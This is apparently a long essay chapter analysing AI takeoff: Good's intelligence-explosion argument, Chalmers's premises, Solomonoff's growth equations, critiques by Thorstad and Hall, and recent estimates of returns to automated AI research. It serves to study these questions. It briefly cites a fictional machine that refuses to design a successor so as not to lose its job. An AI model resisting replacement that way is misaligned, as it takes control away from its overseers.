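A slightly worse model might be far less useful. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs does not necessarily have 95% of the effect. If a job has 20 steps and all of them have to go right, a program that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job in 12% of attempts. At 99% a step, it finishes in 82%. Thousands of copies of the weaker program may add little if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. A modest improvement would then make all the chips running those copies useful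 at once.

People can reduce this effect by checking the work or doing the steps the program gets wrong. Ngo (2020) made this point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, although he was mostly criticising Christiano's side. He argued that an AI can be worth a lot without being good at every part of a job, because people fill the gaps. An animal in the wild has no such help and must be good at everything it needs to do to survive.

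Ngo also pointed out that the size of an overhang depends on how insights and computing power combine. If one can replace the other, steady growth in computing smooths over the irregular arrival of ideas, since a field short of ideas can still advance by using more chips. If an insight instead multiplies what every chip can do, the jump is bigger the later the insight comes. He thought AI had been in the first case when programmers wrote a lot of specialised knowledge into their systems, and was becoming more like the second. That is a reason to keep taking overhangs seriously even when all the chips are in use, but it supports an abrupt arrival only if a large insight is still missing.

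### Chimpanzees and people

Evolution provides one rough precedent for a small change greatly increasing intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy, with a larger prefrontal cortex. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Yet people have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees do not have even a rudimentary space programme. A small change to an AI system might have a similar effect.

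Yudkowsky (2013) gave the comparison its most careful treatment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He mainly studied how much improvements to a mind add to its abilities, which matters for takeoff too. His evidence comes from three sources and also bears on the last step to human ability.

The simplest argument comes from the fossil record. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

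A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should favour smaller brains to save energy. Brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky concluded that better "algorithms" had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

His remaining evidence is mathematical. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a small fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and when it does spread, it takes about

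$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations in a population of N. For a 3% advantage among 500,000 animals, that means a 6% chance and about 875 generations. Much smaller advantages would usually disappear. So improvements to the brain must have kept paying well, or human evolution would have stalled. Engineers can plan ahead, which natural selection cannot, so Yudkowsky expected them to find the same path easier, although evolution has a long head start.

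Yudkowsky himself raised a serious difficulty. A person alone in a forest does not build a rocket. People far outnumber chimpanzees, and they can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. The more of human success these advantages explain, the less is due to better individual brains. A species might also be able to gain these advantages only once. He answered that people may be only a little way past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a skill directly from one head to another. But he admitted that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than all the later improvements.

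Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, objected to the comparison on different grounds. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured being good at it. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would not have had more children. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology or at passing on knowledge, but those changes were not selected for. Traits that are not being selected for can change very suddenly. AI companies, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so they should find the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped. AI Impacts infers that someone who had bred animals for human-like success could probably have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable.

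Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genes turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that could master a huge range of subjects its ancestors had never met. Brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. So there is at least one design for a mind where a small change has an enormous effect, and AI researchers could stumble on one too. This is a good argument that such a jump is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely researchers are to find such a design before they have built many useful systems in other ways.

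Ngo objected that researchers can still miss simple improvements for years, even though they select for usefulness. His example was the field's dismissal of neural networks after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He also suspected that culture becomes valuable quite suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, so a small improvement in copying can double how long a tradition lasts, whatever natural selection favours.

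A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought this missed Christiano's point, which was about what a process selects for, not how cleverly it selects. The commenter compared evolution to a physics student who needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student improves suddenly only because he had never tried to learn algebra before. By contrast, the commenter argued, even rather stupid developers should make steady progress at usefulness if they keep measuring it.

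That defence is strongest where developers measure the ability in question, which they often don't. Ngo noted that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, an easily measured task, in the hope that wider skills would follow. An ability that comes as a by-product can appear as abruptly as algebra did for the student, and developers may learn of it only when they test for it.

Culture poses another problem for the comparison. In human evolution, each brain started learning from scratch and lost everything at death, until people could build on what the previous generation knew. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that ability would jump at that point in any process arranged this way, and that people don't train AI like this. Language models get thousands of years of written knowledge in their first training run, so they can't repeat the jump that people made by acquiring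 it. They might still make a different jump by copying whole skills from machine to machine, which people can't do.

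## Good's argument that machines designing machines would cause an explosion

Good's lizard argument ended with people asking the finished machine to design a larger and cheaper one. That last step is a separate argument about takeoff, because it assumes a very capable machine and predicts what would happen next.

### From the 1959 report to the 1965 paper

Good made an early version of this argument on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM research report developed from a lecture he gave at the company in December 1958. Most of the report is about Rosenblatt's Perceptron, but at the end Good imagined that people had designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and set it to designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines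 and no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

In the report's final paragraph, Good made a different claim, that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", an idea close to von Neumann's threshold. If so, people would go very quickly from having no good machine to having large numbers of excellent ones. He argued that work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers was especially important because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

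The explosion argument does not depend on this claim or support it. Even if machines took two centuries to reach human ability, as in the imaginary history C, they could still design better machines after that.

The best-known version of the argument came six years later and takes only a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good had finished a first draft in April 1963, and he traced the idea back through his earlier writings to a 1951 book review.

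1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage without this condition. According to Gizmodo, writers almost always leave it out, along with the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good wanted the machine built soon, but he did not assume it would be safe. His condition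 is also harder to meet than it looks. The machine would have to be docile before people asked it how to control it, because they could hardly check the advice of something far better than they are at every kind of thinking.

Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. C. F. Carter had estimated that Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

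### How much better, and how quickly?

Good's third step shows only that a machine that designs better than any person can produce better machines than people can. An explosion requires it to produce a machine better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by noting that people designed the first such machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than the one they designed, that is, better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

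Good compared an ultraintelligent machine with any one person, but thousands of people might work on the first such machine, with factories and computers to help them. The machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to do alone what they did together. Its owners could run many copies of it, but only if they had enough computers.

Even if every machine can design a better one, the outcome depends on how large each gain is and how long each round of design takes. Good did not specify either. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 and takes two years to produce its successor.

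| Gain in each round | Length of each round | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2 years every time | 259, after 20 years | No limit, but over 98 years to pass 10,000 if any round runs late |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 2 years every time | 121, after 20 years | Never reaches 122 |
| 10% every time | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on | 259, after just under 4 years | No limit, and all of it within 4 years |
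| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on | 121, after just under 4 years | Never reaches 122 |

All four rows fit Good's phrase "even better machines". In the first row, ability passes 10,000, a hundred times its starting level, after 49 rounds, or 98 years. Few people would call that growth, about 5% a year, an explosion. In the second row, each machine is better than the one before, without end, but the improvements add up to only about 21%.

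The third row is an explosion, and Chalmers gives the same example. Each machine thinks twice as fast as the one before, so it does the same two years of design work in half the time. He credits the idea of ever-shorter rounds to Solomonoff's 1985 paper. The rounds can't literally keep halving, because the 49th would last about a fifth of a microsecond, which is too short to build or test anything.

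Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that if rounds of improvement have a fixed length, ability can't become infinite by any date, however fast the gains grow, because only a finite number of finite gains come before that date. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the noise rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. In AI research, a step might last months or years. Ord expects a period of accelerating growth to end when developers can't shorten the steps any further.

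Larger gains don't by themselves shorten the steps, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, points out. It adds that gains over a few generations do not show that acceleration will last. In the second row of the table, ability rises from 100 to 118 over the first three rounds, which would look encouraging even though the process would be almost finished.

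### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

Chalmers restated the argument to show opponents exactly what they would have to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
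2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds unless something, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

To support the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He admitted that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard.

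Good did not need the second premise, because he started with a machine already far more intelligent than people. Chalmers supported the premise with the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible. Having children is not, and neither is simulating a brain, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. If the first AI were a simulated brain, people would still need another method to go further, though the simulation might help them find it.

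The third premise is Good's explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some proportion, such as 10%, and each machine can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same proportion. Enough repetitions would then reach any level of intelligence. If AI++ meant a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps of 10% would be enough.

This depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough steps. To justify "soon after", he added that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

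Good acknowledged that the explosion might fail in several ways. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, though it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Successive gains might shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which he thought was perhaps the most serious of these technical obstacles. Machines might also become much better at design without becoming better at anything else that people care about.

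Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines would choose not to continue. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. As for machines, Good had mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That answer works for a machine that wants to be more capable, but Chalmers pointed out that people might design machines with no wish to create successors.

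### Whether improvements get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. As he defines it, the hypothesis requires growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence.

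Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He compared Turing with an average person, and argued that a fairly small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through dozens of rounds. It also isn't clear that the difference was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. These replies seem right, though the example might still support the first step of an explosion.

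Thorstad expects AI research to get harder once the easy discoveries have been made. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in the field fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad uses the chip figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supported his own model of an explosion by assuming that computers had been improving at about this pace with roughly constant effort.

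However, the chip figures also show that progress can stay fast while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows. In Good's argument the machines do the research, so research effort grows as the machines improve. Suppose that machines with twice the ability do twice as much research a year, and that the first doubling of ability takes one year.

- If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. All the later doublings fit within four years of the start.
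- If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the tenth takes more than 38 years.

Ideas get harder to find whether or not there is an explosion, so we can't tell from that alone whether one will happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that the measured returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

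Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, replied to Thorstad and other critics partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This is a good reply to the demand for growth over many orders of magnitude. A burst of progress that stopped after making machines ten times as capable as people would fall short of Thorstad's definition, but people would still have to deal with those machines.

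Their mathematical model is more open to dispute. It assumes that doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, and a commenter objected that identical copies would lack the different ideas and training that new colleagues bring. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that kept hiring engineers would have to accept people less talented than her, while copies of Ava would all be equally good and could retrain in different subjects. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots. The objection matters for the example above, which requires that twice the ability produce twice the research.

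### Waiting for experiments and hardware

Research on AI also involves training systems, running experiments and making chips, and faster thinking does not speed up all of these equally. Thorstad borrows some simple arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

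This bottleneck changes the third row of the table considerably. Suppose that a tenth of the first two-year round goes on training and testing that machines can't speed up, while the time for everything else halves each round. Rounds then never take less than about ten weeks. Ability reaches a hundred times its starting level after a little over 13 years, instead of within four. From then on it grows steadily by about 60% a year, which is still very fast but is no longer runaway growth.

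A severe enough bottleneck would stop the explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats thinking and computing power as the two inputs to AI research. If adding one helps little without adding the other, extra artificial researchers will soon run short of computers, and the process will die out. If researchers can make up for scarce computers, perhaps by learning more from smaller experiments, an explosion remains possible, but only if the machines also improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

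Good's suggestion that a machine could acquire new equipment faces the same problem. Someone has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could speed up all of this work by a factor of thousands overnight. He also notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But limits of this kind don't show that growth would stop near the human level. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit but sees little reason to think that people are close to it.

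### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The table gave each machine a single number, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers admits that the choice of scale can decide whether the argument works. Suppose four machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each double the last. On a base-2 logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of how intelligent something is, though that sense is not very precise for machines far more intelligent than people.

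The same problem affects one of Thorstad's objections. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in things like chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair objection to treating hardware as a measure of intelligence. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

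Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It assumes that some ability, such as programming, helps a machine create successors with more of the same ability, and that this ability is linked to the ones people care about, such as doing science. This version is easier to test, because programming is easier to measure than intelligence. But its conclusion is narrower, since a machine might become a superb programmer without becoming any better at biology. Chalmers answers that a superb designer of machines could design another machine that is good at biology. The designer would need a way to tell which of its designs were better biologists, which might mean waiting for experiments on living cells.

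## Solomonoff's 1985 equations for accelerating growth

Solomonoff avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by counting researchers instead. In his 1985 paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which Chalmers credits with the idea of ever-shorter rounds, he treated human computer scientists and the machines working alongside them as one community. He then calculated how fast that community would grow if its research kept making new machines cheaper.

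### Seven milestones

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the invention of new concepts | 1 to 50 years after 1985, and much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps only 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps only 5 or 10 years after B |
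| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in certain fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years more |

Solomonoff thought B was the main bottleneck. Few people worked on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that rely on many facts about one field, was drawing bright graduate students into industry. Japan's "fifth generation" project planned to put many expert systems on one very fast computer. He conceded that this might produce something superficially like E without any general theory. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that people do much of their more interesting thinking unconsciously.

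These estimates put about two decades between a machine of human ability and machines far beyond the whole field. That does not fit well with Solomonoff's feeling in 1967 that AI would be "a sudden occurrence", which the 1985 paper does not mention. Perhaps the sudden part was B, a discovery that might come next year or in fifty years. On his shorter estimates, human-level machines would follow it within about ten years. This explanation suits his lifelong search for one general method, but ten years would still leave time to gain a lot of experience with weaker machines. He may also have changed his mind between 1967 and 1985.

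A third possibility is that Solomonoff expected growth that would look sudden to anyone living through it. His equations describe such growth, but they model takeoff rather than the arrival of the first capable machine.

### Why the community becomes infinite

The equations have three quantities that matter.

- c is the size of the computer science community. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone.
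- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

The community grows as people buy machines, and they get more machines for their money as computing gets cheaper:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx$$

Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community:

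$$\frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The two equations combine as follows.

1. The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx.
2. By the first equation, x is (dc/dt)/R, so dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt.
3. Adding up the changes from the start gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R).
4. Putting this back into the first equation gives

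$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}+R$$

Because dc/dt depends on the square of c, a community twice the size grows four times as fast once c is large. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth, where dc/dt is proportional to c, every doubling takes equally long. In Solomonoff's model, going from 10 to 20 takes about seven months, from 20 to 40 about three and a half, and all the doublings after 10 together take about fourteen months. Solomonoff called the date when c becomes infinite the "infinity point".

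Solomonoff put the infinity point at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, a negligible difference. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity point by only about 17 years, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, about enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would give R = 0.1 and lead to the infinity point in about 2036.

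With R = 0.1, the community grows like this:

| Size of the community | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10.9 |
| Infinite | 11.0 |

The first doubling takes over five years, while the growth from 10 to 100 takes about one year. Someone who had watched the community grow slowly for most of a decade might well think that something had suddenly changed, even though no new discovery or change of policy happens in year 10.

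The feedback from machine researchers causes nearly all of this growth. If people bought the same machines but used them for other work, so that only the human community improved computers, people and machines together would reach only about 4.3 times the starting size by year 11 and would need almost 30 years to reach 100 times that size.

The table also shows that Solomonoff's milestones don't quite match his equations. When c is 1, nobody has bought any machines yet. The machines equal the human community (milestone F) when c reaches 2. The hundredfold community that he identified with G comes 5.6 years after that, about half the 11 years he seems to have allowed.

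Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. But he considered a hundredfold increase very likely before the equations failed.

Solomonoff compared the result to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and lasers, in a single year. People had used nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could understand. He also wanted machines to predict the effects of social policies, although publishing a prediction can change what people do and make the prediction wrong.

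### If each improvement is harder than the last

Solomonoff assumed that halving the price of computing always takes the same amount of research. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find makes this the weakest part of the model. The following extension is an original derivation, not one of Solomonoff's results. It divides the rate of improvement by a power of x:

$$\frac{d\ln x}{dt}=\frac{Ac}{x^b}$$

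If b is 0, this is Solomonoff's equation. If b is 1, each doubling of x takes twice as much research as the one before, and if b is 2, it takes four times as much. The steps above now give

$$x^{1+b}=1+\frac{(1+b)A}{2R}(c^2-1)$$

so once the community is large, dc/dt is proportional to c raised to the power 2/(1 + b). The community becomes infinite at a finite date only if that power is greater than 1, which means b must be less than 1. When b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When b is greater than 1, growth is slower than exponential.

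Here are the years in which the community reaches each size when R = 0.1:

| b | Size 2 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 36.0 | Never |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 80.6 | Never |

All four communities double at nearly the same time, so early counts of researchers would hardly help distinguish an explosion from slow growth. The price of computing would be a better guide. By the time the community has doubled, a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much computing as at the start if b is 0, but only about twice as much if b is 2.

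Thorstad's chip figures imply that b is roughly 0.2, because an eighteenfold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. With that value, the infinity point comes after 14 to 15 years instead of 11.

This value of b is probably too low for a community that adds researchers but no equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the standard research on this subject measures effort in money, which pays for both. If the number of machine researchers grew but the number of laboratories didn't, each new researcher would achieve less.

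In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that there was also an opposing effect. Two scientists working independently do about twice as much as one, but can exchange ideas only through speech and writing. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so he expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive. He also admitted that brain-like hardware might cost 3 to 10 times his estimate. At the rate of progress he assumed, that would add about 6 to 13 years, but he thought the two corrections would partly cancel each other.

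### Hall's reply

Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, a chapter of the memorial volume edited by Dowe, called Solomonoff's equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity. Hall judged that only milestone A had happened by then, and put the others in a different order. He expected working AI to come before a general theory of it, just as engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basics of thermodynamics. He also thought milestones C and D belonged together, because people learn mostly from other people and from books. A machine that could learn from text and turn what it learned into working skills would be fairly close to E.

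Hall was right about the order. Language models learned to read and write English, and then to do useful research, without the general theory that Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck.

Hall made two objections to the infinity point. One, which Thorstad later made too, was that physical work such as building chip factories would hold growth back. In Solomonoff's equations, the price of computing halves every 4/c years, where c is the size of the community. When c reaches 100, the price halves about every two weeks, which is far too little time to design, make and deliver new chips.

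However, this kind of bottleneck leaves most of the practical problem in place. Suppose the price can never halve faster than once a year. With R = 0.1, the limit takes effect after about 8 years, and growth settles to roughly a doubling every year. This removes the infinity point, the absurd part of Solomonoff's result, but the community still reaches 100 in year 13.7, less than three years later than without the limit.

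The other objection was that the model uses infinite resources in a finite time, because people buy a fixed amount of machinery in ever-shorter rounds. That is true of the simplified version Hall described, but not of Solomonoff's equations, which fix spending per year. In the example that starts in 2025, spending up to the infinity point totals about $110 million. Computing power per dollar becomes infinite instead, which is just as impossible.

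Hall also had 25 more years of prices. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of about 152,000 since 1985, whereas Solomonoff's assumption that it would halve every four years gave a factor of about 90. But Solomonoff had set the starting price far too low. Hall estimated that hardware able to run a human-level AI would cost $1 million in 2013, which on his price curve means about $400 billion in 1985, compared with Solomonoff's $10 million. The two errors nearly cancel. Solomonoff expected ten thousand such machines to cost $100 million in 2025, and Hall's curve reaches that price in about 2022.

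Hall expected growth to step up through a series of faster rates, not to become infinite. The American chip industry, Hall's example of a self-improving system, had made rapid progress for about 15 years while reinvesting a steady 28% of its output. Hall also suspected that reaching von Neumann's threshold for self-improvement takes something closer to a community than to a single human-level machine, because small isolated human societies have tended to lose technologies. Once AI and faster manufacturing came together, probably in the 2030s or 2040s, Hall expected the economy to grow by 70% to 100% a year, compared with about 5%.

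### Estimates for AI research

Recent studies mostly examine whether better algorithms alone, with the number of computers fixed, could keep progress accelerating once AI does the research. This removes Hall's factories from the feedback loop, because a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, r is 1/b. Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

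Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the last was entirely above 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which could easily give a figure that is too high or too low.

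Chan and colleagues used the average of these central estimates to work out what might happen after full automation. By this calculation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months and, if nothing stopped it, would reach an infinity point about two months later. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because computers have physical limits, but they don't know how far progress could go first.

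The main weakness of these estimates is that they come from years when companies were rapidly adding computers. Some algorithms help much more on large systems, so researchers may have credited software with gains that needed more hardware. That would make r too high for the case that matters here, when the number of computers stays fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes r too low.

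Experiments may be a separate bottleneck. The baseline estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* implies that researchers and computers can replace each other fairly easily. But nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the data behind that estimate rule out a software explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

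Even if r starts above 1, the explosion might be short. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that it has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined whether AI was already improving fast enough to sustain this feedback before full automation. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. They estimate that a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that the return to research is about 1, which means that this efficiency gain requires about 15% more research effort. Each one-point gain is therefore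 enough to produce the next only if it makes research at least 15% more productive.

So far it seems to have been less. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points. The company's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, which averages about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely an overestimate.

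An average may not show a recent change, though. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight had each added more than 15%, the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising, so their result is good evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the final months.

Solomonoff assumed that enough copies of one machine can replace any research community. Tadepalli (2026) questions this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which lets a company run more artificial researchers on the same computers, from capability, the share of research tasks that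 AI can do at all.

An explosion requires both the share of tasks AI can do and AI's efficiency to increase fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited computing makes research just six times as productive, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is more than 350 times. But a company that automates more tasks without making AI more efficient has to spread the same computers over all of them.

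Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, based partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The estimated return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both have to be above 1 for an explosion, which happens in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. The simulations leave out shortages of computers for training and experiments, so the true chance may well be lower.

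Whether an explosion happens depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. It never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of those with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

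## The case for preparing before machine intelligence arrives

The possibility that machine intelligence might arrive abruptly or set off an explosion is a reason to start on safeguards today only if early work will be useful when the machines come and worth more than the same work done later. Solomonoff, Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky each gave a different reason for starting early, and not all of them depend on a sudden arrival.

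### Warning time and lead time

Suppose machine intelligence has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, and safeguards take ten years to develop. If work starts now, the machine comes first with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If work starts in ten years, the safeguards are twenty years away and the probability is 33%. Here are the results for other yearly chances:

| Chance of arrival each year | Machine comes first if work starts now | Machine comes first if work starts in ten years |
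|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% |

None of these figures depends on an abrupt arrival. They are the same whether the machine is the last in a long line of slightly weaker ones or the first that works at all. In imaginary history A, people could watch machines improve for 20 years before 1970, but if safeguards took 25 years to develop, people would have had to start work on them in 1945.

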